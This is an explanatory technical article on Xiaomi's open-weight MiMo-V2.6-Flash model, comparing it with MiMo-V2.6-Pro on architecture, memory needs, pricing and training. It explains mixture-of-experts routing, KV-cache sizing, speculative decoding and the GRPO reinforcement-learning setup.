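# MiMo-V2.6-Flash: size, performance, price and uses compared with MiMo-V2.6-Pro

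## What MiMo-V2.6-Flash is and where it came from

MiMo-V2.6-Flash is an AI model from Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of smartphones and electric cars. Xiaomi released it on 21 September 2026 with a larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and anyone can download both. Flash takes in text, images, audio and video and answers in text. It has 310 billion parameters, compared with Pro's 1.02 trillion. On Xiaomi's own service, Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, about a third of Pro's prices of $0.435 and $0.87 (Franzen, 2026, *'Better than DeepSeek'*).

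Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and providers bill by the token. A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model, such as Flash or Pro, is one whose weights anyone can download and run, even if the maker doesn't publish its training data and code.

Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer holds many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Their size is therefore measured both by total parameters, which are all the numbers stored in the model, and by active parameters, the smaller share that processes any one token. Flash has 15 billion active parameters and Pro has 42 billion, according to the technical report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

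Xiaomi trained both models mainly to work as agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reacting to the results. For example, it might open a software project, run the tests, read the error message, edit a file and run the tests again. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. The same model can do better in one harness than in another, so Xiaomi trained with several.

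Most of what is new in V2.6 concerns reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored higher. One complete attempt is called a rollout, or trajectory. An agent's rollout can exceed 100,000 tokens, so RL on agent tasks takes a lot of compute.

### From MiMo-V2-Flash to MiMo-V2.6

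Xiaomi first used the name Flash in December 2025, when it released MiMo-V2-Flash. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash* announcement lists 309 billion total and 15 billion active parameters, and the smaller model in the family has stayed almost exactly that size since. Unlike V2.6-Flash, MiMo-V2-Flash handled only text. Xiaomi trained it with a context window (the most tokens a model can take into account at once) of up to 256,000 tokens, about a quarter of what V2.6-Flash accepts.

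The next generation came in two sizes, MiMo-V2.5 and the larger MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Xiaomi began public testing of both on 23 April 2026 and published their weights soon afterwards. Both had a context window of one million tokens. V2.5 could take in images, video and audio as well as text, while V2.5-Pro, which Xiaomi aimed at complex coding and agent work, was text-only. In June Xiaomi added MiMo Code, an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal.

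The public first saw V2.6 while it was still being trained. In mid-September, before either model had a price or published specifications, Xiaomi opened a dashboard where anyone could follow the RL training of Pro and Flash. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026), it showed reward curves, the number of rollouts, the time per training step, the running cost of computation and the models' coding scores. Luo Fuli, who heads the MiMo team, said the team had spent nearly six months after V2.5 studying how far RL could scale, although the period was a little under five months counting from the start of V2.5's public test. The run was unusually open to view, but every number on the dashboard came from Xiaomi's own training logs.

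The release followed within days. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 dates it to 21 September in *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026). Franzen's article went up that evening, Pacific time, when it was already the morning of 22 September in Beijing, so both dates are in circulation. Luo wrote an essay for the release, *The Hard Road to Scaling Up RL*, calling V2.6 very likely the largest single RL run in the open-source world so far. This is Luo's own estimate, and many laboratories do not publish the figures needed to test it.

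A month later Xiaomi replaced its hosted V2.5 models. From 14 October it redirected requests for V2.5 to V2.6-Flash and requests for V2.5-Pro to V2.6-Pro, and at 10 a.m. Beijing time on 21 October it shut down the old models, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026). Prices stayed the same, but for customers who moved from V2.5 to Flash, the default maximum answer length rose from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens. A program that relied on the old default to limit spending could therefore receive, and pay for, much longer answers.

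The closure applied only to Xiaomi's own service. Anyone who has downloaded the V2.5 weights can keep running them, which would not be possible if the model had been available only through an API.

On 4 December 2026, the price tracker ModelIndex.ai still listed V2.6-Flash as available from Xiaomi and seven other providers, with a release date of 21 September (*MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). There was no sign by then of a newer Flash model.

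### The models in the family

The names are easy to mix up, partly because Xiaomi called the smaller model "Flash" in V2, dropped the suffix in V2.5, and brought it back in V2.6.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Place in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | December 2025 | 309B total, 15B active | Earliest Flash model |
| MiMo-V2.5 | April 2026 | About 310B total | Predecessor of V2.6-Flash |
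| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | April 2026 | 1.02T total, 42B active | Predecessor of V2.6-Pro |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | September 2026 | 310B total, 15B active | Smaller, cheaper main model |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | 1.02T total, 42B active | Flagship |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-UltraSpeed | September 2026 | No separate figure | Faster version of Pro |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | September 2026 | 9B | Small research model trained on MiMo's output |

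Pro-UltraSpeed is a variant of Pro, not Flash. Xiaomi says it generates output up to 20 times as fast as ordinary Pro. It wasn't among the downloads Xiaomi posted on release day, so it appears to be a faster way of serving Pro rather than a model with its own weights.

Unlike the rest, the 9-billion-parameter model started as Qwen3.5-9B, an existing small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Xiaomi trained it further on 77.4 billion tokens of data that MiMo had generated. Training a smaller model on the output of a larger one is called distillation. Xiaomi wanted to give researchers a shared starting point for their own RL experiments, on a model far easier to run than Flash. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, distillation raised the small model's score from 32.0 to 44.6, and further RL raised it to 47.6.

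### Predecessor, origin and file names

Flash replaced V2.5, and Xiaomi redirected V2.5's traffic to it. The two models also match in size, since Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-DFlash*, a repository of V2.5 files, has 311 billion parameters. ("DFlash" refers to a technique for faster text generation and is unrelated to the Flash model.) V2.5-Pro, with 1.02 trillion total and 42 billion active parameters according to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* description, is similarly close in size to V2.6-Pro. The blog post *小米 MiMo V2.6-Flash 升級解析* (17802032796, 2026) instead compares Flash with V2.5-Pro and concludes that the model shrank by more than two-thirds while becoming much more capable and gaining sight and hearing, but V2.5 already handled images, video and audio.

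Xiaomi kept both model sizes nearly constant between generations, so the improvement has to come from something other than the number of parameters, and training is the obvious candidate. It is easy to mistake Flash for a smaller successor to V2.5-Pro, because the technical report's table of final results has a column for V2.5-Pro and none for V2.5. The table shows how far Flash has overtaken the old flagship, but not how much it improves on V2.5, the model it replaced.

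The same blog post wrongly says Flash started from a 9-billion-parameter base model. Xiaomi trained Flash as a 310-billion-parameter model on 48 trillion tokens before RL began, and the 9B model learned from MiMo's output. The error probably comes from the last part of the *MiMo-V2.6* report, where Xiaomi uses the 9B model as the common starting point for a separate set of RL experiments.

The file names don't make clear which stage of training the downloadable Flash comes from. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face, the website where it publishes its weights, lists the two main models as "MiMo-V2.6-Flash-RL" and "MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL". But Xiaomi followed RL with a final stage that it calls MOPD2, in which several specialised teacher models correct the student's own output token by token. There are therefore at least two candidates for the downloadable Flash: the checkpoint (a saved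 copy of the model) from the end of RL, and the one from after MOPD2.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, Flash scored 65.7 at the end of RL and 67.9 after MOPD2, while Pro fell slightly, from 72.6 to 71.9. Taken literally, the suffix "-RL" would mean the earlier checkpoint. But Xiaomi put the technical report, which includes results from after MOPD2, in the same repository as the Pro-RL files, so the company may be using "RL" as a label for the whole release. No note in the collection clarifies which is meant. Rerunning the benchmark might not let an outsider tell the checkpoints apart either, since Flash's two scores are only about two points apart.

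It is also unclear whether the hosted model, which Xiaomi sells as plain "MiMo-V2.6-Flash", is the checkpoint that people download. Until Xiaomi clarifies this, its final benchmark scores are best read as results for the finished model, and only provisionally as results for the downloadable files. Hosts also differ in how they serve Flash. ModelIndex.ai lists Darkbloom's version as storing the model's numbers in 4 bits with a context window of 66,000 tokens, and Xiaomi's as using 8 bits with a window of 1.05 million.

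### The licence and what came with the weights

The licence is MIT, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice, and which comes without a warranty. Franzen names it for V2.6-Pro, and Xiaomi had already applied it to V2-Flash and both V2.5 models. A company can run Flash on its own machines, train it further on its own data and build a paid product on it without asking or paying Xiaomi.

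Xiaomi released more than weights. The technical report sets out the architecture and training method of both models. Alongside it came an RL framework, the software that runs such training from end to end, and a set of minimal harnesses whose parts researchers can recombine. There were also about 7,000 training tasks, each paired with a way of checking the result:

- about 3,000 software-engineering tasks, checked by running tests
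- about 2,000 web-development tasks, graded on how the page looks
- about 1,000 tasks in reproducing known security flaws, checked by fixed rules
- about 1,000 office and knowledge-work tasks, which another model judges against a list of criteria

About 1,000 more tasks cover music generation. These sets are probably a selection from what Xiaomi used. Flash's own run had 30 steps of 1,568 prompts each, or about 47,000 prompts if none repeated. Its coding tasks included requests from Xiaomi employees and material licensed from data vendors.

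Xiaomi did not publish the pre-training corpus, and the report describes the text only by kind (web pages, books, academic papers, code). This is normal for the family. The European Open Source AI Index's *MiMo* entry also lists V2-Flash as having open weights and training data specified only at a high level. "Open-weight" is therefore a more exact description of Flash than "open-source", the term Xiaomi and much of the press prefer.

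Xiaomi included the base models in the V2.5 release, meaning the versions from before the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant or agent. On release day, the V2.6 collection held only Pro-RL, Flash-RL and the 9B model. Without a copy of Flash from before RL, outside researchers cannot repeat the run from its starting point, even if they could pay for the computation. They can test the method at a much smaller scale by applying it to the 9B model with the published tasks and seeing whether the model improves in a similar way.

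## Size, memory and long inputs

The "size" of Flash can mean its total parameters, its active parameters or the memory it occupies. Total parameters determine the download size and how much memory a server needs to load the model. Active parameters determine most of the computation for each token. Memory use also depends on how many bits the server uses for each parameter and how much text the model is processing.

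Flash has 30% of Pro's total parameters but 36% of its active ones. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. That comes to 30 billion operations for Flash and 84 billion for Pro, leaving aside the work of looking back over earlier text. Pro is therefore 3.3 times as large as Flash but does only about 2.8 times as much arithmetic per token. *MiMo-V2.6* gives these dimensions:

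| | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 310B | 1.02T |
| Active parameters | 15B | 42B |
| Layers | 48 | 70 |
| Layers with sliding-window / global attention | 39 / 9 | 60 / 10 |
| Experts per layer / used for each token | 256 / 8 | 384 / 8 |
| Numbers that represent a token inside the model | 4,096 | 6,144 |

### How a token reaches its experts

Flash and Pro are both transformers, the standard design for language models. They represent each token as a list of numbers, which every layer updates in two stages. First, attention adds information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward network transforms the result for each token separately. Xiaomi divides the feed-forward stage into experts in every layer except the first, which has a single network.

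In the other 47 layers of Flash, the routing works as follows:

1. The router, a small set of learned weights, turns the token's 4,096 numbers into 256 scores, one for each expert.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight experts process the token, while the other 248 do nothing for it.
4. The layer combines the eight outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and passes the updated list on.

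The next layer has its own 256 experts and its own router, which makes a new choice. By the last layer, a token has used 376 of Flash's 12,032 experts. In Pro, each router chooses eight of 384 experts, and a token uses 552 of 26,496 in total.

According to NVIDIA's documentation for Xiaomi's V2-Flash, whose text architecture V2.6 inherits, the router scores each expert separately from 0 to 1 and applies a correction called a bias. In models of this type, the bias usually spreads tokens more evenly across the experts. The scores can be so close that a tiny rounding difference between two programs changes which expert is chosen. Xiaomi therefore recorded the choices made during RL rollouts and replayed them in training, and it froze the routers for the whole RL run.

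The router chooses among these expert networks separately for each token at each layer. Any division of labour among them develops during training, and nobody assigns them subjects such as law or programming. The experts are unrelated to the teacher models in MOPD2, which Xiaomi used only during training.

The published parameter counts suggest that experts make up about 98% of both models. Each token uses one thirty-second of Flash's experts and roughly all of the rest of the model. If the experts hold E billion parameters and the rest holds R billion, then E + R = 310 and E/32 + R = 15, which gives about 304.5 billion for the experts and 5.5 billion for the rest. For Pro, where each token uses one forty-eighth of the experts, the same calculation gives about 999 billion and 21 billion.

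A server has to keep all of Flash's parameters in memory, because the next token may use any of them. Flash therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as a 15-billion-parameter model, but a computer with room for only 15 billion parameters cannot run it properly. The saving also shrinks on a busy server, where tokens from many users pass through each layer together and use most of the experts between them. The server then has to read far more than 15 billion parameters from memory at each step.

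### How much memory the weights take

At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, Flash's weights take up 310 GB and Pro's take up 1,020 GB. Xiaomi released V2-Flash and the main V2.5 models in 8-bit form. It trained V2.6 with MXFP4, which stores each number in 4 bits.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. MXFP4 partly makes up for this by giving each block of 32 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so one block can cover very small values and another much larger ones. The scale factor adds a quarter of a bit per number, for a total of 4.25 bits. At that rate, Flash would take 165 GB and Pro 542 GB.

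The real files are somewhat larger because the 4-bit format suits some parts of the model better than others. According to the *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-FP4-DFlash* description, Xiaomi converted only the experts in V2.5-Pro because they tolerate low precision best and hold the vast majority of the parameters. Xiaomi also used MXFP4 for the experts during V2.6's RL rollouts. If everything outside the experts stays at 16 bits, the totals rise to about 173 GB for Flash and 573 GB for Pro.

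An independent listing supports these estimates. The *MiMo (Xiaomi)* page from vLLM, widely used open-source software for running models on servers, lists 208 GB for V2.6-Flash and 680 GB for V2.6-Pro. For the older 8-bit models, it lists 374 GB for V2.5 and 1,224 GB for V2.5-Pro, almost exactly 1.2 bytes per parameter. Weights at 8 bits take 1 byte each, so the page seems to add a fifth as working room. Without that margin, the V2.6 figures are 173 GB and 567 GB. The page labels both V2.6 models "FP8", an 8-bit format, but Flash's 309 billion parameters would take about 309 GB at 8 bits, more than the page lists.

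| Memory | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All weights at 8 bits | 310 GB | 1,020 GB |
| All weights at 4.25 bits | 165 GB | 542 GB |
| Experts at 4.25 bits, the rest at 16 | about 173 GB | about 573 GB |
| vLLM's listing, apparently with a margin | 208 GB | 680 GB |
| KV cache for one million tokens, at 16 bits | 23 GB | 51 GB |

Xiaomi's comparison of the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of V2.5-Pro shows little sign that halving the number of bits made the model worse. The 4-bit version scored higher on SWE-bench Pro (58.8 against 57.2) but lower on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of software repair (77.4 against 78.9). It also scored one point lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Differences this small, in both directions, look more like noise than a real loss of quality. However, these are Xiaomi's own results for an earlier and larger model, and Flash may not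 behave identically. One advantage for Flash is that Xiaomi introduced the 4-bit format before RL began, so the model learned most of its agent skills with the experts already in that format.

### Why Hugging Face lists Flash as 159B

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face lists Flash at 159B and Pro at 524B, about half their true parameter counts. The most likely reason is that an automatic count treated each pair of 4-bit numbers as one parameter. Computers handle memory in whole bytes, so software commonly packs two 4-bit numbers into one byte.

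Packing parameters in pairs would account for the listed counts. Flash's 304.5 billion expert parameters would become about 152 billion entries, and the remaining 5.5 billion parameters and the 1.1 billion in the image and audio encoders would bring the total to 159 billion. The same calculation for Pro gives 522 billion, close to the listed 524 billion given that "1.02 trillion" is rounded. Both sums assume the count leaves out the scale factors. The older 8-bit models, which store one parameter per byte, show no such gap. Hugging Face lists Xiaomi's V2.5-DFlash files at 311B, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Series* page lists V2-Flash at 310B.

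This explanation is inferred from the numbers and does not come from Xiaomi, but a real 159-billion-parameter Flash would contradict the technical report. Someone who reads the 159B label as the parameter count and allows half a byte per parameter will plan for about 80 GB, less than half of what the weights need.

### What hardware this implies

Large models usually run on data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), and the memory on each GPU determines the minimum number needed. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 GB, the older H100 has 80 GB and the newer B200 has about 180 GB. A typical server holds eight GPUs.

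The deployment guides for the previous generation give a starting point, since its models match Flash and Pro in size but use 8-bit weights. vLLM's *MiMo-V2.5* guide specifies four H200s, which have 564 GB in total. The guide for Xiaomi's V2-Flash also lists four H200s, or about 320 GB of memory on other hardware, which would leave only about 10 GB beyond the weights. For V2.5-Pro, vLLM specifies eight H200s, whose combined 1,128 GB is enough for the weights but less than the 1,224 GB in vLLM's own listing. The guide for SGLang, another open-source program for running models, provides more memory by using 16 H200s or H100s across two servers, or eight B200s in one.

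At 4 bits, the memory requirement falls by almost half. Flash needs 208 GB by vLLM's estimate, which fits on two H200s (282 GB). Pro's 680 GB would need at least five H200s, and in practice probably eight, because the software usually divides a model evenly among two, four or eight GPUs. A single server with eight H200s would hold Pro comfortably, but one with eight H100s would not, because it has only 640 GB.

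These are minimum sizes, and a commercial service will often use more. Xiaomi's sample command for the 4-bit V2.5-Pro spreads the model over 16 GPUs and limits the context to 65,536 tokens, although far fewer GPUs could hold the weights. Extra GPUs make room for more simultaneous users and split the work of reading the weights.

A user on NVIDIA's developer forum described running V2.5 with 4-bit weights on two DGX Sparks, which are desktop machines with 128 GB of memory each (*MiMo-V2.5 + DFlash speculative decoding on a 2× DGX Spark pair*). Flash should fit on similar equipment, but not on a 32 GB gaming card, which could hold less than a fifth of the weights.

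### Attention and the KV cache

Flash's weights take up the same amount of memory however long the input is. The input itself needs more memory as it gets longer, and Xiaomi designed the attention layers largely to limit that growth.

In an attention layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it adds to the current one. Several heads do this in parallel with different learned weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the server keeps them in the KV cache. Without it, the model would reprocess the entire text for each new token.

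A token can use everything before it in a global layer, but only the last 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, in a sliding-window layer, where the server can discard older keys and values. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a repeating pattern of five sliding-window layers to one global layer. The 48 layers form eight of these groups, but Xiaomi also made the first layer global, so 39 layers use a sliding window and nine are global.

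For the nine global layers, the size of the cache follows from the published dimensions. Each layer has 64 query heads, but they share just four sets of keys and values. A key has 192 numbers and a value has 128, and each number takes two bytes at 16 bits:

9 layers × 4 sets × (192 + 128) numbers × 2 bytes = 23,040 bytes per token

Flash's nine global layers, with four sets of keys and values in each, need 23 KB of memory per token, or 2.3 GB for 100,000 tokens and 23 GB for one million. The 39 windowed layers add about 26 MB in total, however long the input is. Pro has ten global layers with eight sets in each, so it needs 51 KB per token, or 51 GB for one million. If all 48 of Flash's layers were global, a million tokens would take 123 GB.

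The design therefore cuts the cache by a factor of 5.3. SGLang's guide to Xiaomi's V2-Flash gives a reduction of nearly sixfold, which matches the regular five-to-one pattern without the extra global layer at the start.

The saving matters most when a server has many users, because they share one copy of the weights but each conversation needs its own cache. Twenty agents with 150,000 tokens of context each would need 69 GB of cache with Flash and 154 GB with Pro. If all of Flash's layers used global attention, the agents would need 369 GB, more than twice the size of its 4-bit weights. Storing the cache at 8 bits halves all these cache sizes but may reduce accuracy.

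A server uses a KV cache for every request, whether or not the customer gets a discount for cached input, which is a billing category. A provider can charge less for cached input because it has kept the KV cache from an earlier request and can skip that part of the work. A compact cache lowers the provider's cost of doing this.

### What the design gives up

Most layers can attend only to a window of 128 tokens. Information can travel further by passing from one windowed layer to the next, but five in a row reach back only about 640 tokens. Anything earlier has to come through the nine global layers. The model should be able to answer a question that depends on one distinctive sentence in a long contract, because a single global layer can find it. It is less clear how well nine layers can compare dozens of scattered clauses.

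Xiaomi tried to limit the loss in V2-Flash with what it calls an attention sink bias. Normally, a head's shares of attention across tokens must add up to 100%, so the head has to attend to tokens in its window even when none are relevant. The sink is an extra option that absorbs this unwanted share. According to SGLang's guide, it preserves performance on long inputs.

In its announcement of V2-Flash, Xiaomi also explained why it chose the sliding window over linear attention, which compresses all earlier text into a summary of fixed size. Xiaomi said that in its experiments the window gave better overall results in general ability, long texts and reasoning, and that its fixed-size cache was easy to fit into existing software. This comparison doesn't show how much accuracy either method loses compared with global attention in every layer, which matters to users with very long documents.

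There is little evidence of how well V2.6-Flash uses long inputs. Xiaomi trained it with inputs of up to one million tokens, and about 3% of its RL tasks were in a category called context following. But the final results in *MiMo-V2.6* cover only agent tasks and include no test of recall or comprehension over long inputs for either model. Some agent tasks are long, and rollouts in RL averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. Those averages overstate how much text the model handled at once, because one rollout can contain several separate conversations and a harness can shorten the history. Flash's good coding scores are therefore evidence that the design works on long tasks, but mostly at lengths well below the limit. Flash accepts up to one million tokens, but how reliably it uses inputs near that length has yet to be measured.

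### Images, video and audio

The main network can't process images and sounds directly, so Flash has separate encoders that convert them into lists of 4,096 numbers, which are placed in the same sequence as the text. Flash and Pro use encoders with the same specifications, which total only 1.1 billion parameters, although Pro's larger main network may make better use of their output.

The vision encoder has 681 million parameters. It divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and passes them through 28 layers: 24 use sliding windows and four are global. Some windowed layers read the patches row by row and others column by column, so information spreads in both directions. The encoder then merges each square of four patches into one input for the main network. At full resolution, a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image would take 1,024 places in the context window, as much as several pages of text.

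For video, each patch covers two successive frames. A video's share of the context window depends on its resolution and on how many frames the software samples. At two frames a second and 512 by 512 pixels, for example, each second would take 256 inputs and an hour would take about 920,000, nearly the whole window.

Audio is far more compact. It passes through two encoders, with 308 million and 127 million parameters:

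- The first starts from a spectrogram, a record of how strong the sound is at each pitch over time. It reduces this to 25 frames a second and describes each frame with 20 codes. The first code gives a rough match, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error.
- The second combines the 20 codes into a single representation of the frame, then joins every four frames into one input.

The main network thus receives 6.25 inputs per second of sound. An hour of audio takes up 22,500 positions, about 2% of the context window. If each of the 20 codes took up a separate position, the same hour would take 1.8 million, more than the window holds.

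Xiaomi trained the first audio encoder on 20 million hours of speech, music and other sound, but the company's final results include no test of listening or video comprehension, so they don't show how well Flash follows an hour-long recording. They do include tests of visual coding and computer use, which both rely on images and give some evidence of how well Flash works with screenshots and designs.

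Flash outputs only text. It can write the code for a web page, a vector drawing or a 3D scene, but it cannot directly generate a photograph or speech.

### Drafting several tokens at a time

A language model normally writes one token per pass through all its layers. For each pass, the GPU has to read many weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. *SGLang Day-0 Support for MiMo-V2-Flash Model* (2025), from LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, presents V2-Flash as built for fast text generation through two designs, the sliding windows and a method of predicting several tokens at once.

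The V2.6 models use a newer version of that second idea, called speculative decoding. A small draft model guesses what comes next and the main model checks the guesses. Flash's draft model has five layers and proposes seven tokens at once, based on the last confirmed token and the main model's internal results for the preceding text. The main model checks all seven in a single pass, which takes little longer than producing one token because the GPU reads most of the same weights either way. If the first four guesses pass and the fifth fails, the server keeps the four, replaces the fifth with the main model's own choice and discards the rest, so one pass yields five tokens.

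The checking rule keeps the text's probabilities the same as if the main model had written it alone, so a poor draft wastes time but does not make the answer worse. The draft model uses sliding-window attention over at most 1,024 earlier positions, so its work does not grow as the conversation gets longer.

How much time this saves depends on how predictable the text is. For V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi reported that the average number of tokens accepted per check was:

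- 6.30 for web development
- 5.56 for mathematics problems
- 4.54 for short programming exercises
- 4.29 for software repair
- 3.18 for general conversation

The user with two DGX Sparks found a wider range with V2.5, from about 1.5 for free-form prose to more than six for structured output, such as the formatted commands an agent uses to call tools. Drafting made prose generation only 24% faster but made structured output two to three times as fast. The same user had already doubled the speed by updating the software and reducing the context window, so comparing speeds before and after all the changes would have overstated the draft model's effect.

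Both sets of figures come from V2.5 models, and no equivalent breakdown exists for V2.6-Flash. The figures suggest that Flash will gain most in the agent and coding work Xiaomi trained it for, and least in essays or conversation. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives a lower maximum for the older method, which reached 3.6 accepted tokens and made generation 2.6 times as fast. In V2.6's RL runs, the newer draft model averaged 31% more accepted tokens than the older one.

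A longer draft gives the main model more work, because it has to check every proposed token, including those it rejects, and each token may use a different set of experts. For the large batches in RL, Xiaomi shortened the draft block from eight positions to six. The number of accepted tokens hardly changed, and the whole system produced about 6% more text.

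## How the model was trained and what that cost

Xiaomi trained Flash in five stages: pre-training, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL) and MOPD2. Pre-training used by far the most computation. Xiaomi describes RL in the most detail, and it is the only stage with a published cost.

### Pre-training

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of material. Xiaomi started with text alone, then attached the image and audio encoders and trained the whole model on text, images, video and sound together. The vision encoder, paired with a small language model, had already been trained on more than four trillion image tokens. Inputs were up to 32,000 tokens long at first and up to 256,000 later. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes the same progression for the first Flash model.

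| Pre-training | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text stage | 26 trillion tokens | 27 trillion tokens |
| Mixed-media stage | 22 trillion tokens | 3 trillion tokens |
| Total | 48 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Estimated arithmetic operations | 4.3 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |

The token counts come from *MiMo-V2.6*. The last row is an estimate based on a standard rule that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. For Flash, that is 6 × 15 billion × 48 trillion. The rule leaves out the encoders and the computation needed to look back over long inputs.

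Flash has 36% of Pro's active parameters but took about 57% as much computation to train, because it was trained on 60% more tokens. The extra tokens all came from the mixed-media stage, where Flash was trained on seven times as much material as Pro.

Xiaomi probably didn't pre-train Flash from scratch for this release. It reports the same size and the same 48 trillion training tokens for Flash's predecessor, MiMo-V2.5. Similarly, Xiaomi pre-trained the text-only V2.5-Pro on 27 trillion tokens, the same number as in V2.6-Pro's text stage, so V2.6-Pro's further three trillion tokens of mixed media may have added image and audio understanding to the old base. 新智元 says the pre-trained base did not change between generations, but does not attribute this to Xiaomi.

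The shared base is still an inference. The technical report doesn't state that V2.6 started from V2.5's weights, and Xiaomi may have counted tokens differently for the two releases. But if the base isn't shared, Xiaomi repeated a training run of about 4 × 10^24 operations within five months and stopped at the same token count, which seems less likely. If the base is shared, outsiders can already download it as MiMo-V2.5-Base, but not the later checkpoint from which RL began.

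### Mid-training and supervised fine-tuning

Mid-training continues the prediction task on material chosen for the model's later work. For V2.6, Xiaomi mixed recorded agent trajectories from coding, office, visual and research tasks with high-quality text, whole code repositories, images, video and audio. Most of the computation used inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, and a final stage extended the limit to one million. Xiaomi doesn't give a token count for mid-training, so the estimates above leave it out.

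Xiaomi also used this stage to prepare for RL on very large batches. Besides introducing the 4-bit number format, it changed the optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. Pre-training had used AdamW, which sets the size of each weight's change separately. In early RL experiments on mixed tasks, Xiaomi found that AdamW gained less and less from larger batches, so it switched most of the network to Muown. This is a variant of a newer optimiser called Muon, which treats each matrix of weights as a whole and evens out the change across its directions. Earlier research had found that switching a model between the two types of optimiser could harm it, but Xiaomi saw no sudden rise in prediction error when it switched.

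The model then went through a short round of supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate demonstrations of good work. RL started from the resulting checkpoint.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Each RL step began with 1,568 tasks. The model attempted each one 16 times, which produced 25,088 rollouts and between 2.7 and 3.7 billion tokens to learn from.

Flash and Pro each went through 30 such steps in under six days, producing 752,640 rollouts and roughly 80 to 110 billion tokens per model. By the six-operations rule, updating Flash on that many tokens took up to 10^22 operations, about 0.2% of its pre-training compute. The true share is higher because the rule leaves out generating the rollouts, grading them and attending to long histories, but RL on this scale still used little compute compared with pre-training.

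Coding dominated the tasks:

| Type of task | Share | Tasks per step, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, including competition problems | 68% | 1,066 |
| Visual design | 13% | 204 |
| General tool use | 12% | 188 |
| Cybersecurity | 4% | 63 |
| Context following | 3% | 47 |

Xiaomi mixed all of these into every run, drawing on 25 data sources and, by 新智元's count, 21 harnesses. Luo Fuli's slogan for this method is "You Only RL Once". For V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi had instead trained separate specialist models in mathematics, safety, tool use and other fields, then merged them.

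### How scores change the weights

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, so it needs no separate estimate of the task's difficulty.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts pass and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward, here 0.25, so each pass gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +0.94, so a pass counts for more when passes are rare. Xiaomi's graders also adjust these values for the quality of the work.

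For one task, the quantity that training tries to reduce is:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ (r × M × A × log p)

The sum Σ runs over every token that the model wrote in the 16 attempts, and N is the number of those tokens. Text that came back from tools doesn't count. The other terms are:

- **p** is the probability that the current model gives to the token.
- **A** is the advantage of the attempt that contains the token. When A is positive, raising p lowers the loss. When A is negative, lowering p does.
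- **r** is the current model's probability for the token divided by the probability it had when the model wrote it. It corrects for changes to the model since then.
- **M** is 1 if r lies within set limits and 0 if it doesn't. The limits started at 0.2 and 5, so training ignored a token whose probability had changed more than fivefold.

Xiaomi adjusted the limits during the run to keep the model's choices from becoming too narrow or too random. It also averaged the loss task by task instead of over all tokens in the batch, because this kept the answers from getting longer too quickly.

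When all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, every simple pass-or-fail advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. Xiaomi filters out such groups, which is one reason to make so many attempts. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, four attempts all fail in 81% of cases, but sixteen all fail in only 44%. More attempts make hard tasks usable more often, but each task takes more compute.

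### Running the attempts asynchronously

Some agent tasks take far longer than others. Across Xiaomi's 25 data sources, the average rollout time varied by a factor of 66 and the average number of generated tokens by a factor of 90. If the system waited for every rollout to finish before updating the model, most of the GPUs would sit idle until the few slow rollouts finished.

Xiaomi instead runs generation, grading and training side by side. When enough graded groups are ready, the system pauses the unfinished rollouts, updates the weights and resumes the rollouts with the new weights. The KV cache still holds results from the old weights, so the server must reprocess each rollout's whole history before generating the next token. Large batches reduce this extra work because they mean fewer updates for a given number of rollouts.

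A single rollout can therefore contain text from several versions of the model. Xiaomi allowed training to use text up to four updates old, and the ratio r compensates for the difference between versions.

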